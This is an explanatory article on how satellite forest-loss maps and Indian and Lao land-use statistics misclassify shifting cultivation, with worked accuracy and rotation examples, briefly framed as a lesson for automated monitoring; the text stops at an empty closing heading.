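# When automated monitors misread what they watch: shifting cultivation in satellite forest maps and the lessons for AI monitoring

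## Shifting cultivation, forest maps and fixed lists of categories

In shifting cultivation, farmers clear a plot, crop it for a few years and then leave it to regrow before clearing it again. It is also called swidden, rotational farming and, in Northeast India, jhum. Farmers practise it across the humid tropics, whose forests the rest of the world watches most closely.

Much of that watching relies on maps that software makes from satellite images. Such software is an automated monitor, a system that assigns labels to records of activity (images here, text or computer logs elsewhere), which people or rules then act on. It can assign only the labels its designers gave it. Many forest maps have labels for forest and for cropland but none for land that alternates between the two. The same problem can arise when software screens what people post online or what AI agents do on a computer, but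 people can check a forest map by visiting the land.

### One plot through a full rotation

A family practising shifting cultivation might start with about a hectare of tall forest. In the dry season they fell the trees and undergrowth, let the debris dry and burn it. The ash fertilizes the soil, and the fire kills pests. According to *Estimating the Consequences of Fire Exclusion for Food Crop Production*, farmers in southern Cameroon clear between December and February and traditionally leave useful trees standing. After the burn, the family plants food crops, such as cassava or upland rice, until yields drop or weeds take over.

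After that comes the fallow, when the plot regrows into scrub and then young forest. *Soil Carbon Stocks Decrease following Conversion of Secondary Forests to Rubber* reports that people in one township in southwest China, where rubber has since replaced the practice, cropped a plot for one to three years and left it fallow for five to twenty. A fallow plot is still part of the farm. Its soil recovers, and farmers go on gathering much of what they need there. Dressler, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of swidden decline on livelihoods and ecosystem services*, define the system by its fallow, which must last long enough for woody plants to dominate the plot. Then the family clears the plot again. In the worldwide records behind *Small-scale livelihood and cultural fire* (2026), typical intervals between burns range from under five years to more than thirty, with a median of 8.8.

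From orbit the same plot is a series of numbers. The American Landsat satellites, whose images underlie most long-running forest maps, measure how strongly each patch of ground reflects light in several bands. Healthy leaves reflect near-infrared light (NIR) strongly, while the water in them absorbs shortwave infrared (SWIR). A common index combines the two:

moisture index = (NIR − SWIR) / (NIR + SWIR)

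The index is high over tall forest. It drops abruptly when the family fells and burns the plot, because dry debris, ash and soil have replaced the leaves. Crops raise it for part of the year. It climbs during the fallow and can come near its old level while the trees are still young. It drops sharply again at the next clearing.

Jakovac, Dutrieux and colleagues used this saw-tooth pattern in *Spatial and temporal dynamics of shifting cultivation in the middle-Amazonas river* (2017) to reconstruct the history of the land around 31 river communities near Tefé in Brazil. They assembled 350 Landsat images from 1984 to 2015, ran an algorithm that searches each field's series for sudden breaks, and sorted the breaks with a classifier trained on field visits and interviews with farmers. The fields averaged about three quarters of a hectare. In 2014, 84% of the farmed landscape was fallow and 16%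 was under crops. A single image therefore shows mostly young forest with scattered small clearings, and identifying the rotation requires the whole series.

### How widespread it is, and why people dispute it

Heinimann, Mertz and colleagues (2017), in *A global view of shifting cultivation*, divided the tropics into one-degree cells, roughly 110 kilometres on a side, and inspected 2,817 of them by eye. They found signs of shifting cultivation in 62%. In more than half of those cells, it took up less than a tenth of the land. They estimated the total area of fields and fallows at about 280 million hectares, the size of Argentina, and warned that the figure needs further validation. It is still better founded than the 1,000 million hectares that other researchers had repeated, which Heinimann and colleagues traced through the citations to a source that does not contain that number.

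The number of people involved is even less certain. Nath, Reang and Sileshi (2022), in *The Shifting Cultivation Juggernaut*, give 200 to 300 million in 64 countries. *A complex adaptive systems model of labour reciprocity and normative reasoning* cites estimates ranging from 300 million to a billion people who rely on shifting cultivation to some extent. Heinimann and colleagues say that nobody knows the number.

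Governments have tried to end shifting cultivation for more than a century. Nath and colleagues describe how colonial administrations in Asia, and the independent states after them, set out to eradicate it in the name of forest conservation. Critics called the farmers "forest eaters", and several countries made the practice a crime. Nath and colleagues want governments to accept it as "a rational land use system". They argue that officials count land as deforested when much of it is fallow and returning to forest. They also cite work that found, in some farmed landscapes, 50 to 80% of the plant and bird diversity of natural forest. Some of their evidence is slight. They rely on a 1993 study of one Vietnamese watershed for the claim that deforestation does not track shifting cultivation.

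A stronger part of the defence concerns what replaces shifting cultivation. *Crop booms as regime shifts* reports that, in a study area in Laos, 89% of the land under shifting cultivation in 2001 had been converted to rubber by 2017, and that forest loss in the area had harmed biodiversity. Dressler and colleagues cite studies in which farming with long fallows stores at least as much carbon as single-species tree plantations. They observe that governments in Southeast Asia nonetheless press farmers to switch to plantation crops, even where there is no evidence that the switch helps.

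Other researchers stress that the practice itself is changing. Near Tefé, the average fallow shrank from 6.4 years before 2001 to 5.1 years afterwards, and Jakovac and colleagues warn that repeated short rotations slow regrowth, cut yields and cause lasting soil degradation. *Contact in context* (2026) reports that, according to residents in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, fallows fell from 5–10 years to two or three after cattle farming pushed their fields out of the savanna and into the forest. Harvests declined, and ferns and an invasive shrub colonised the resting plots, leaving what some residents called "dead forest".

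Farmers also open new plots in old forest. In *Global extent and drivers of tree cover loss*, Tyukavina, Poulson and colleagues (2026) examined a worldwide sample of places for 2018. Of the tropical tree cover loss they attributed to shifting cultivation, 17% was in primary forest (forest with no known history of clearing), and the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Borneo stood out. Around Tefé, old-growth forest made up an average of 36% of each year's clearing between 1987 and 2014, although that share fell steadily. These figures don't fit the picture of a closed and timeless rotation, but they don't support the "forest eater" picture either, since most of the clearing was outside old forest, largely on land that farmers had used before.

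The two sides are often talking about different clearings. A farmer who recuts a ten-year-old fallow removes young trees that will grow back if the next fallow is long enough, but ten years of regrowth cannot restore old forest cleared for a new plot. Nath and colleagues accept that fallows have shortened in many regions but reply that there is no evidence of collapse. This is a weak answer because yields and regrowth can decline for decades without collapsing. Judging the practice fairly from a map therefore requires knowing whether a clearing is new or repeated and how long the land rested before it, neither of which a single image shows.

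### Land cover, land use and the loss record

A single image shows land cover, which is what is on the ground, such as trees, scrub or bare soil. Land use, by contrast, is what people do with the land over time. Ten-year-old trees are the same cover whether they are in a fallow due for cutting next year or in a reserve recovering from a fire.

Conservation Strategy Fund's *Why is it so difficult to measure deforestation?* illustrates the difference between land cover and land use with an imaginary Bolivian farmer who burns ten hectares for crops and loses control of the fire, which destroys a hundred. Land cover changes on all hundred hectares, but land use changes on only ten. A few years later the farmer gets a loan and turns some of the accidentally burned land into pasture. Because that land is no longer forest by then, a year-by-year comparison of maps shows no deforestation there.

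Tree cover loss is the removal of trees from a pixel for any reason, whether permanent or temporary. Deforestation is the conversion of forest to another land use. The definition used by the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO), which UN Indonesia's *Deforestation* reproduces, includes conversion whether or not people caused it and excludes logged land where the forest is expected to grow back.

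Shifting cultivation does not fit neatly into that scheme. FAO's definition of forest, as the agroforestry federation EURAF quotes it, includes "abandoned shifting cultivation land" on which trees are regenerating. But farmers have not abandoned land they leave fallow. The definition does not settle how to classify this rotation, so each mapmaker has to decide whether to count the first clearing of old forest as deforestation and every later one as ordinary farm work, or to treat the whole rotation as a temporary disturbance within a forest.

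The choice of what to count changes the totals considerably. Tyukavina and colleagues estimate that the world lost 27.7 million hectares of tree cover in 2018, while FAO estimates deforestation at about 10 million hectares a year for 2015 to 2020. Most of the gap exists because tree cover loss includes more than deforestation does. In the 2018 sample, long-term conversion to other uses accounted for 29% of the loss, or about 8 million hectares, which is fairly close to FAO's figure. Shifting cultivation accounted for another 17.2%, which Tyukavina and colleagues class as temporary loss. Most of the remainder came from plantation harvests, forestry and fire.

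The best-known record of tree cover loss is the Global Forest Change dataset, which Matthew Hansen and colleagues at the University of Maryland first published in 2013. It divides the world's land into Landsat pixels about 30 metres on a side, or 0.09 hectares, so an average field near Tefé would fill eight or nine of them. According to Google's data catalogue, each pixel has a figure for canopy cover in 2000, counting only vegetation taller than five metres, and a code for the year of loss, now running from 2001 to 2025. A separate layer for forest gain stops at 2012. Many people use the data through the Global Forest Watch website, whose documentation, *Tree cover loss* (2021), defines loss as the clearing of at least half the tree cover in a pixel, with a threshold that varies by place and time. It also warns that "loss" is not the same as deforestation.

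The dataset records only the first loss in each pixel since 2001, and the loss code stays in place when the trees grow back. A landscape of fallows can therefore keep adding recorded loss for years while its total tree cover holds steady.

MapBiomas Alerta, a Brazilian system in which people check each alert against high-resolution images, excludes shifting cultivation, according to a comparison with the Maryland data by Global Forest Watch (2026). The Maryland data include shifting cultivation and selective logging, which is probably one reason they show more forest loss in Brazil.

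### Label sets, training and accuracy

A monitor's label set, which technical writers also call an ontology or taxonomy, is the fixed list of categories it can assign. The yearly maps of MapBiomas Bolivia, as described by Conservation Strategy Fund, use fourteen labels. Two are for kinds of forest, three for other natural vegetation, three for farming (pasture, agriculture and a mosaic of uses typical of smallholders) and six for land or water without vegetation, from towns to glaciers. None is specifically for shifting cultivation. Tyukavina and colleagues included shifting cultivation in their legend, but they assigned that label by hand. One expert went through the mapped clearings, consulted regional specialists and looked at three further years of imagery. The expert labelled a clearing as shifting cultivation if it was small, had no yearly bare soil from tilling, and had shrubs or trees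 returning by the end of the third year.

Software usually learns its labels from examples. To find the clearings, Tyukavina and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of 600 blocks of land measuring five kilometres by five. An interpreter looked through the images for 2018 and marked sample pixels as "tree cover loss" or "no tree cover loss". The algorithm used these labels, and the marked pixels' reflectance values in all the images, to build fifteen decision trees. Each tree is a branching sequence of yes-or-no tests on the values, such as whether shortwave infrared in August exceeds a certain level, and the algorithm picks the tests that best separate the examples. The fifteen trees together then labelled every other pixel in the block. The team checked the result, added examples where it was wrong and trained the classifier again.

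A classifier of this kind gives every pixel one of the labels from its training, unless its designer has built in a way to abstain. A pixel that resembles none of the training examples still falls on one side or the other of each test, and its label looks like any other on the map.

To score a map, people check a sample of places against better evidence, such as a field visit or sharper images, and tabulate the mapped class against the true one. Here is an invented example with 200 points picked at random:

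| Mapped as | Truly forest | Truly shifting cultivation | Truly permanent cropland | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 90 | 18 | 2 | 110 |
| Shifting cultivation | 6 | 20 | 4 | 30 |
| Permanent cropland | 4 | 12 | 44 | 60 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 50 | 200 |

The correct points lie on the diagonal and total 90 + 20 + 44 = 154 of 200, an overall accuracy of 77%. Each row gives a user's accuracy, the share of cases with a given label that truly belong to that category. Of the 30 points mapped as shifting cultivation, 20 are correct, so user's accuracy is 20/30, or 67%, and the other 33% are commission errors. Each column gives a producer's accuracy, the share of cases truly in a category that received its label. Of the 50 points where shifting cultivation truly occurs, 20 were labelled correctly, so producer's accuracy is 20/50, or 40%, and the other 60% are omission errors. Someone who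 visits a spot labelled as shifting cultivation will therefore find it there two times in three, but someone who uses the map to find out where the practice occurs will miss most of it, despite the overall accuracy of 77%.

The accuracy table of Heinimann and colleagues swaps the names "user's accuracy" and "producer's accuracy". Of the 20 cells classified as having a "moderate" amount of shifting cultivation, 16 were correct, which is a user's accuracy of 80%. Those 16 were among 25 cells that truly had a moderate amount, which gives a producer's accuracy of 64%.

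The original evaluation of the Global Forest Change data found that, averaged worldwide, 13% of the mapped forest loss was not real loss (commission errors) and the map missed 12% of the real loss (omission errors). Global Forest Watch cautions that the model often misses clearings in smallholder landscapes, so the data are less accurate in sub-Saharan Africa, where such clearings are common.

If we remove shifting cultivation from the invented label set and retrain the classifier, it will label each of the 50 plots as forest or permanent cropland. If the people who check the map use the same shortened list, they must also choose between those two labels, and the table loses the column in which the mistake would have appeared. Overall accuracy may even go up. Shifting cultivation has become a missing category, a practice that occurs in what the monitor watches but has no label of its own.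 What happens to such a practice, and to the people who live by it, once others act on the map? Can anyone find and correct the error when the usual score doesn't reveal it?

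## How a cleared fallow becomes recorded forest loss

Suppose a family in the hills of Mizoram, in Northeast India, cuts three quarters of a hectare of fallow that has been regrowing for ten years. The family has farmed the plot before and will let it regrow again after two years of crops. By the following spring, the clearing can be part of a national total that newspapers call deforestation, even if the satellite data contain no mistakes.

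### From a hillside to a tribunal

When the family fells and burns the young trees, the eight or so Landsat pixels over the plot darken in the near-infrared band. The algorithm behind the Global Forest Change data marks them as loss and assigns a year. According to Global Forest Watch, the data's producers are 75% confident that a loss happened in the year shown and 97% confident that it happened within a year of it. At this point the map is correct, because the plot has lost its trees.

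Another monitor might record nothing. PRODES, the Brazilian space agency's official system for the Amazon, counts only clear-cuts larger than 6.25 hectares, more than eight times the size of this plot.

The pixels are then added up, and Global Forest Watch publishes the totals for countries and states. Global Forest Review's *Indicators of Forest Extent* explains that these are gross figures, which don't account for trees that grew in the meantime. Readers can't correct for this by subtracting the published figures for tree cover gain, because gain and loss were measured by different methods, and Global Forest Watch warns against the subtraction.

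The news site The Wire recounts that in April 2024 the *Indian Express* ran an agency report that India had lost 2.33 million hectares of tree cover since 2000. Five northeastern states accounted for 60% of the loss, with 324,000 hectares in Assam and 312,000 in Mizoram. The outlet Madhyamam described Assam's figure as hectares "being deforested". On 20 May the National Green Tribunal, India's environmental court, opened a case on its own initiative because of the news report. It treated the loss as a sign that someone had broken three environmental laws, including the Forest Conservation Act, and told three government bodies to explain.

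Farming like the Mizoram family's probably explains much of the loss. Northeast Now's *Forest Loss in India* attributes 1.39 million hectares of the national loss from 2001 to 2024 to shifting cultivation and 620,000 to permanent agriculture. (Its total is 2.31 million hectares, slightly less than the total a year earlier. A running sum of losses cannot shrink, so the data or the counting method must have changed.) The agency report put the loss in humid primary forest at 414,000 hectares. Even if shifting cultivation had caused all of that, nearly a million hectares of the clearing attributed to it would lie outside mapped primary forest. This bound is rough because the two sets of figures cover slightly different years and not all land outside primary forest is fallow.

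In August a member of parliament asked the government about the 2.33 million hectares. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change replied in *Loss of forest cover* (2024) that India's tree cover had increased by 14,276 square kilometres between the 2001 and 2021 editions of the official forest survey. But in that survey "tree cover" means small patches of trees outside the recorded forests, so the ministry's figure left out the forests the question was about. Forest cover is a separate and much larger figure. Mizoram had 17,990 square kilometres of forest cover in 2023 and only 568 of tree cover, according to Down To Earth's *Daily Court Digest* (2025). The ministry added that Global Forest Watch uses "different criteria and methodology", which is true and a good reason not to compare the two numbers.

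### Three errors with different remedies

Three kinds of error can arise between a change on a plot and a court case about it. The simplest is a detection error, in which the sensor or the algorithm is wrong about what happened on the ground. Cloud may hide a clearing until the plot is green again, or the algorithm may mistake seasonal leaf fall for felling. Sharper images, more frequent passes and better training examples all help reduce these errors.

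The coarse label "tree cover loss" is correct, by its own definition, for both the family's cleared fallow and an old forest that a company clears for a mine. Someone who wants to know whether India is running out of forest needs to tell the two apart, and sharper images of the felled trees won't separate them if both clearings still get the same label.

The last kind, a misreading, happens after the map is finished, when a reader mistakes one label for another. A misreading can exaggerate a loss or play it down. Madhyamam read loss as deforestation, while the ministry's reply substituted India's category of tree cover for the one Global Forest Watch uses. The mistake is common in headlines. Esterman (2026), in *Despite a drop in deforestation in 2025, forest losses pile up*, correctly describes 746,168 hectares in five Mekong countries as lost tree cover, but the headline refers to deforestation.

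Coarse labels are easy to misread. The Indian agency report also placed 95% of the loss since 2013 in "natural forests". Global Forest Review's glossary defines these as forests that grow with little or no human intervention. Fallows regrow without being planted, so a good part of this "natural forest" may have been fallow farmland. The Wire mentions only one caution from the agency report, which concerned comparisons between years rather than the difference between loss and deforestation.

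Labeling tree cover loss by cause can remove the family's plot from the total without changing the pixels. According to *Annual Tree Cover Loss Data Explained*, Global Forest Review uses a proxy for deforestation in some of its analyses. The proxy includes loss to permanent agriculture, mining, energy projects and settlements, but includes loss to shifting cultivation only in humid tropical primary forest. It would therefore exclude the Mizoram fallow but include a new plot in such forest, which is roughly the distinction most people would want.

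### How accurate the pixels are

Detection errors still occur, at rates of 12 to 13% worldwide and much higher where farmers practise shifting cultivation.

In the newest test, Tyukavina and colleagues compared the Global Forest Change map for 2018 with their own maps of 600 sample blocks, made from images with a resolution of three to ten metres. The two estimates of worldwide loss were within 10% of each other. Agreement was very high where machines had cleared land for pasture, crops or timber, but low where people had cleared land by hand for shifting cultivation, which lowered the agreement for Africa as a whole. Agreement was higher in the Democratic Republic of the Congo than in neighbouring countries because farmers there are cutting into primary rainforest, and its removal is easier to see from orbit than the removal of young regrowth. The map is therefore least reliable in landscapes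 of fallows, even though its global total is about right. For such places, Tyukavina and colleagues suggest using the map to decide where to sample, and then measuring the samples.

Kinnebrew, Ochoa-Brito and colleagues, in *Biases and limitations of Global Forest Change and author-generated land cover maps*, found an error in the other direction. They made their own maps of three groups of protected areas in Bolivia, Brazil and Peru, and the land within 20 kilometres of them, for 2008 and 2018. Global Forest Change consistently showed more deforestation than their maps did. At each site, they used high-resolution images to inspect 200 pixels where the two products disagreed. They concluded that Global Forest Change overestimated deforestation, that their own maps underestimated it, and that the true figure probably lay between the two.

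Many of the disagreements involved mixed pixels, in which no single land cover filled more than 80% of the pixel. These are a serious problem for small farms because a square field of three quarters of a hectare is less than three Landsat pixels wide, so nearly every pixel over it also covers some neighbouring land.

Other disagreements arose because the maps measured different things, not because of detection errors. Kinnebrew and colleagues compared the state of the land at two dates, while Global Forest Change records events between them and has no data on regrowth after 2012. If farmers cleared a pixel in 2013 and trees had returned by 2018, the recorded loss is real but doesn't measure net change. Part of the "overestimate" therefore comes from using a coarse label for a purpose it doesn't suit. The comparison map's labels were coarse too. Its seven classes included none for young regrowth,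 and the team labelled land as agriculture where they couldn't tell pasture from very early forest. The sites, where the pressures include ranching, gold mining and small farms, are also not typical shifting cultivation landscapes, so the size of the bias may differ elsewhere.

### A thousand hectares in rotation

The cost of a coarse label is easiest to calculate for a landscape in which nothing changes. Take a village that farms 1,000 hectares, with two years of crops and ten of fallow on every plot. A full rotation lasts twelve years, and the village spreads its clearing evenly:

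cleared each year = 1,000 / 12 ≈ 83 hectares

under crops at any time = 2 × 1,000 / 12 ≈ 167 hectares

in fallow at any time = 10 × 1,000 / 12 ≈ 833 hectares

Every year the farmers cut the oldest 83 hectares of fallow and leave another 83 to regrow. A perfect algorithm would record 83 hectares of tree cover loss in the first year, a total of 167 by the end of the second and all 1,000 by the end of the twelfth. Someone who then looked up the village would see every hectare listed as lost, even though 833 hectares were regrowing, as at the start, and there had been no deforestation.

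This assumes that every fallow counts as tree cover when farmers cut it, meaning that ten years of regrowth is taller than five metres and dense enough for the algorithm to detect. Where fallows last only two or three years, as residents in parts of the Democratic Republic of the Congo describe, many plots would not qualify, and their clearing would not appear in the data.

In the thirteenth year the village cuts another 83 hectares, but the dataset records no loss because it keeps only the first loss in each pixel, as Global Forest Review confirms. Recorded loss stays at zero for as long as the rotation continues on the same land. A reader who sees steady loss for twelve years and then none might well credit a forest protection programme.

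Real records are messier because the algorithm misses some clearings and later catches some of the plots it missed. According to Global Forest Review, revisions to the method for the data from 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2023 onwards have also, together, made it better at detecting small-scale shifting cultivation, among other things. The table shows how three invented detection rates would affect the record of the same village, assuming the chance of missing a clearing doesn't depend on whether the algorithm missed that plot before.

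| Share of clearings detected | Recorded loss per year, years 1–12 | Recorded loss per year, years 13–24 | Total recorded after 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% throughout | 83 ha | 0 ha | 1,000 ha |
| 50% throughout | 42 ha | 21 ha | 750 ha |
| 40%, then 90% | 33 ha | 45 ha | 940 ha |

Although the farmers did the same thing in all three rows, forest loss appears to end in the top row, halve in the middle row and rise by about a third in the bottom row. The table also shows why better detection would not solve the problem. Raising detection from 50% to 100% makes the data a more accurate record of tree cover loss, but it moves the 24-year total from 750 hectares to 1,000, further from the true deforestation figure of zero.

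To account for the changes in method, Global Forest Review uses three-year averages for long-term trends and disregards the rise in loss after 2012 in places such as Central Africa and tropical Asia. Neither step adds the second clearing of a plot back into the data.

Tyukavina and colleagues provide a partial measure of how much the single-entry rule matters in practice. They counted any loss in 2018, whether or not it was the first, and found that 17% of the tropical loss from shifting cultivation was on land that the global map had already recorded as lost between 2001 and 2017. In the imaginary village the share would be 100%. The real share is lower partly because some fallows are older than 17 years and some clearing is in primary forest, and probably also because the map missed many earlier clearings. The share should grow as the record gets longer, since each year more fallows will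 be cleared for a second time within it.

By default, Global Forest Watch counts loss only where tree canopy covered more than 30% of the ground in 2000, which excludes areas that have regrown since. If fallows in the village take four years to reach that density, then half its land, the 167 hectares under crops and the 333 hectares of youngest fallow, would have been below the threshold in 2000. The site would show 83 hectares of loss a year for six years and nothing after that, for a total of 500. Without the threshold, the full data would show 1,000 hectares. When Global Forest Watch compared its 2025 figures for Indonesia with those of Auriga Nusantara, an Indonesian environmental group that updates its forest baseline every year, it dropped the threshold to capture losses in regrowing forest.

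Mizoram looks somewhat like the example. Global Forest Watch recorded 312,000 hectares of tree cover loss there up to 2023, yet the state told the tribunal, in a related case, that its forest cover grew by about 50,000 hectares between 2001 and 2023. Both can be true if most of the cleared land regrew. However, the state was defending itself, and The Wire reports criticism from mapmakers and scientists that the national survey may overstate India's forest cover, so the match between the example and the official numbers is suggestive at most. The survey also records rotations as loss. Assam told the tribunal that the decline the survey found in the state's recorded forests came mainly from one hill district, Dima Hasao, and attributed the loss there to jhum.

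### The Lao forest map

Laos's definition of forest accounts for shifting cultivation more explicitly than most countries' definitions do. The European Forest Institute's *Forest and Land-Use Monitoring in Lao PDR and the EU Deforestation Regulation* (2026) describes how Laos divides forest into two categories.

Current Forest is land of at least half a hectare where the tree trunks are at least 10 centimetres thick at breast height and the crowns cover at least 20% of the ground. Lao officials chose trunk thickness over tree height because they found it tracks crown cover more reliably in Lao conditions and makes analysts less likely to map rice paddies with scattered trees as forest.

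Potential Forest is land that was forested in the past, now falls short of the thresholds because of some disturbance, should return to forest if people leave it alone, and has not been permanently allocated to another use such as a settlement or fixed farmland. Most of it is classed as either Bamboo or Regenerating Vegetation, which includes fallows. Laos treats both Current and Potential Forest as forest land in its greenhouse gas accounts.

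A plot in rotation moves between classes as follows:

| Stage of the plot | Lao class | Counts as forest land |
|---|---|---|
| Under crops | Upland Crop | No |
| Young fallow | Regenerating Vegetation (Potential Forest) | Yes |
| Older fallow that meets the thresholds | Current Forest | Yes |
| Cleared again and cropped | Upland Crop | No |

The fallow thus has a category, which it would not have in a simple division into forest and non-forest. But each category describes a stage, and none covers the whole rotation, so the system moves a plot out of forest at each clearing and back in with each new fallow. According to the European Forest Institute, the system records some transitions as forest change "even where long-term land use remains unchanged". The Lao government explicitly accepted this, on the grounds that the method fits its policy of stabilising shifting cultivation and increasing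 forest cover over time.

The effect is milder than in the Global Forest Change data because Laos compares maps several years apart. It has produced them for 2005, 2010, 2015, 2019, 2022 and 2025, partly to keep short-term disturbances in shifting cultivation areas from cluttering the results. In the five years between two such maps, the imaginary village's farmers cut 417 hectares, but 250 of those are back in fallow by the second map. The comparison shows 167 hectares changing from forest to cropland and another 167 from cropland to forest. Any gap of two to ten years gives the same result. The net change is zero, so only someone who quotes the losses without the gains would conclude that the village is deforesting its land.

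Lao officials therefore knew the label was coarse when they adopted it, and they chose it because of what the government wants the land to become. Under these rules, a stable rotation is steadily recorded as forest loss, and the national forest figures improve when farmers give up the rotation and let the plots grow back. This makes the map useful for tracking the policy, but poor evidence that the policy is needed.

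According to the European Forest Institute, the Lao system also counts tree-crop plantations as forest once they meet the thresholds, whereas the EU's deforestation law treats them as farmland. A hillside permanently converted to rubber can therefore appear as forest on the Lao map, while a neighbouring one that returns to young woodland after every two years of crops keeps appearing as forest loss.

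## When the map has no category for the practice

Laos gives fallow land a label, but India's national forest map has no class for the fields or fallows of shifting cultivation. The Forest Survey of India, an agency of the environment ministry, maps the country's forest cover from satellite images every two years. Its reports have blamed shifting cultivation for forest losses in the northeast. Researchers remapped one district in the state of Meghalaya with classes for shifting cultivation, and comparing the two maps shows which classes the national map gives this land.

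### Two maps of the Garo Hills

West Garo Hills rises from the Bangladesh border to about 1,400 metres. Farmers there usually crop a plot for two years before leaving it fallow. In *Farms or Forests?*, Kurien, Lele and Nagendra (2019) mapped the district for the farming year 2013–14. They chose the map's classes based on the disputes that people use such maps to settle. People concerned about wildlife need to distinguish old forest from fallows and plantations, while those concerned about farming need to distinguish active fields from fallows, and young fallows from old ones. The team trained a classifier on two Landsat images and seven months of fieldwork.

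| Land use, 2013–14 | Square kilometres | Share of mapped area |
|---|---|---|
| Active shifting cultivation | 612 | 18.2% |
| Young fallow (up to 10 years) | 483 | 14.3% |
| Old fallow (11–20 years) | 211 | 6.3% |
| Areca, cashew and rubber plantations | 1,003 | 29.8% |
| Old-growth forest | 327 | 9.7% |
| Wet rice | 287 | 8.5% |
| Mixed gardens and other crops | 248 | 7.4% |
| Water and cloud | 200 | 5.9% |

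Fields and fallows together cover 39% of the district, more than any other land use. Old-growth forest covers less than a tenth, most of it in one reserve in the eastern highlands. For the same two years, the Forest Survey of India reported forest cover of 79%.

Much of the difference comes from the survey's definition of forest. In 2025, a member of parliament asked why rubber and coconut plantations count as forest. The government's reply, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change's *Indian State of Forest Report (ISFR) 2023* (2025), defines forest cover as any land of at least one hectare where tree canopy shades at least 10% of the ground, regardless of ownership or legal status. The definition "includes orchards, bamboo, and palm". A hectare can therefore be 90% open and still count as forest. Cashew orchards and old fallows easily qualify.

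But the definition explains only part of the gap. Kurien and colleagues added up everything on their map that looks like forest from above (old growth, plantations and old fallows) and got 46%. The coarse label therefore accounts for about 36 of the 69 percentage points between their old-growth figure and the official forest figure, and leaves the other 33 unexplained.

Some young fallows also have enough canopy to qualify. If all of them did, along with all the mixed gardens, the total would be 67%. The official district is also 344 square kilometres larger than the area the team mapped, because of boundary differences the team could not resolve. Even if all that extra land were forest, the share would be only about 70%. To reach 79%, the survey must have counted some cropland as forest. That could be legitimate if trees in the fields shaded a tenth of the ground, but Kurien told Mongabay-India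 that the fields and rice farms contain very few trees with large crowns. The survey's analysts more likely misread some of the land, which is a detection error in addition to the problem of the coarse label.

The team's own map often mixes up old fallows and old forest, so the 9.7% is uncertain. But those errors can't affect the 46%, which includes both classes, and the active fields were among the classes the team mapped best.

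### Farmland in the statistics, wasteland in the atlas

India's agriculture ministry publishes land use figures based on village records rather than satellite images. The Department of Agriculture & Farmers Welfare's *National Metadata Structure (NMDS) of Land Use Statistics at a Glance* (2026) sets out the nine classes used in these figures, which a technical committee recommended in 1948. The classes suit a plain where a farmer ploughs the same field every year and occasionally rests it. A field rested for the current year is a "current fallow", and one rested for between one and five years goes into a second fallow class. After five years it becomes "culturable waste", a class for land left uncropped "for some reason or the other", including unused scrub and jungle.

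A ten-year fallow is therefore classified as waste halfway through its rest. Both critics and defenders of shifting cultivation want farmers to let their land recover for longer, but the longer they do, the more of it counts as waste in the statistics. A village that shortened its fallows to four years would have no fallow land counted as waste.

The forest class in these statistics includes all land that is legally forest or that officials administer as forest, with or without trees, along with any crops growing there. For West Garo Hills it came to 45%, close to the 46% of tree-like land that Kurien and colleagues found, but the two figures measure different things. The village records may also be incomplete. According to the Department of Agriculture & Farmers Welfare's *Land Use Statistics Concepts & Definitions* (2021), many states have tracts with no village papers, and statisticians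 fill these gaps with estimates from the agricultural censuses of 1995–96 and 2000–01. This may well apply in the Garo Hills, where the government has not mapped village boundaries.

The Wastelands Atlas of India is the only official source that maps shifting cultivation by name. Its other classes include ravines, salt-affected soil, mine dumps and glaciers. Its annex, *Definitions of wastelands classes adopted in the Project* (2024), divides the practice into "current" areas, where the image clearly shows clearing or burning, and "abandoned" areas, which farmers have left idle for more than one year but less than five. According to the annex, abandoned areas tend to get mixed up with forest. A fallow older than five years has no class of its own, so the atlas no longer maps it as wasteland unless an analyst takes it for scrub. The agricultural statistics do the opposite and start counting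 a fallow as waste at five years.

The next table applies all the label sets to one plot, taking the definitions as written and assuming the plot is not legally forest.

| Stage of the plot | Forest Survey of India | Land use statistics | Wastelands Atlas | The 2019 field-based map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year field | Not forest | Net area sown | Wasteland, "current" | Active shifting cultivation |
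| Second-year field | Not forest | Net area sown | No class | Active shifting cultivation |
| Fallow, third year | Forest if canopy reaches 10% | Fallow | Wasteland, "abandoned" | Young fallow |
| Fallow, eighth year | Forest | Culturable waste | No class | Young fallow |
| Fallow, fifteenth year | Forest | Culturable waste | No class | Old fallow |
| Fallow, twenty-fifth year | Forest | Culturable waste | No class | Old-growth forest |

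### The missing fields

The official sources also disagree with the 2019 map about the land farmers are currently cropping, which should be the easiest part of the rotation to see. Kurien and colleagues put active fields at 18.2% of the district. The closest official figures they found were 3% in the atlas and 2% in the agricultural statistics.

The 2% is the weaker comparison. The statistics have no class for shifting cultivation, so its area can't be looked up, and the team used "barren and unculturable land" as the closest match. But the ministry's own definitions put a hillside under rice in "net area sown", so the 72 square kilometres of barren land may be mostly rock and have little to do with farming.

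The atlas figure estimates nearly the same thing, but it falls short partly because farmers in the district burn a plot before the first crop and usually only clear it before the second. An analyst who maps freshly cut and burned land in the dry season will find the plots entering their first year and miss those entering their second. Mapping all bare ground instead would include fields that farmers have just left fallow, so Kurien and colleagues used images from two seasons. A plot that was fallow in November and bare by April is entering its first year, while one that was harvested in November and cleared again by April is entering its second.

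On that reasoning the atlas should show about half of the 612 square kilometres, or 306, but it showed 115. The atlas figure dates from 2008–09, and shifting cultivation had if anything declined by 2013, so correcting for the difference in years would only widen the gap. The atlas's definition therefore accounts for some 300 of the missing square kilometres, and poor detection for most of the other 190. The atlas's minimum mapped area of 2.25 hectares may have contributed. A field the size of the Mizoram family's plot, three quarters of a hectare, would be too small to appear unless it adjoined the neighbours' fields.

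The atlas's figures for fallow are even less stable. Kurien and colleagues took their figure of 463 square kilometres of "abandoned" shifting cultivation in 2008–09 from the 2011 edition. A later edition (Department of Land Resources, 2024) revises that figure to 124. For 2015–16, it reports 112 square kilometres of current and 169 of abandoned shifting cultivation, which together make up two fifths of the district's wasteland but less than 8% of the district. It also reports 367 square kilometres of open scrub, which Kurien and colleagues point out is often young fallow in a landscape like this one.

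### Blaming a practice that is not on the map

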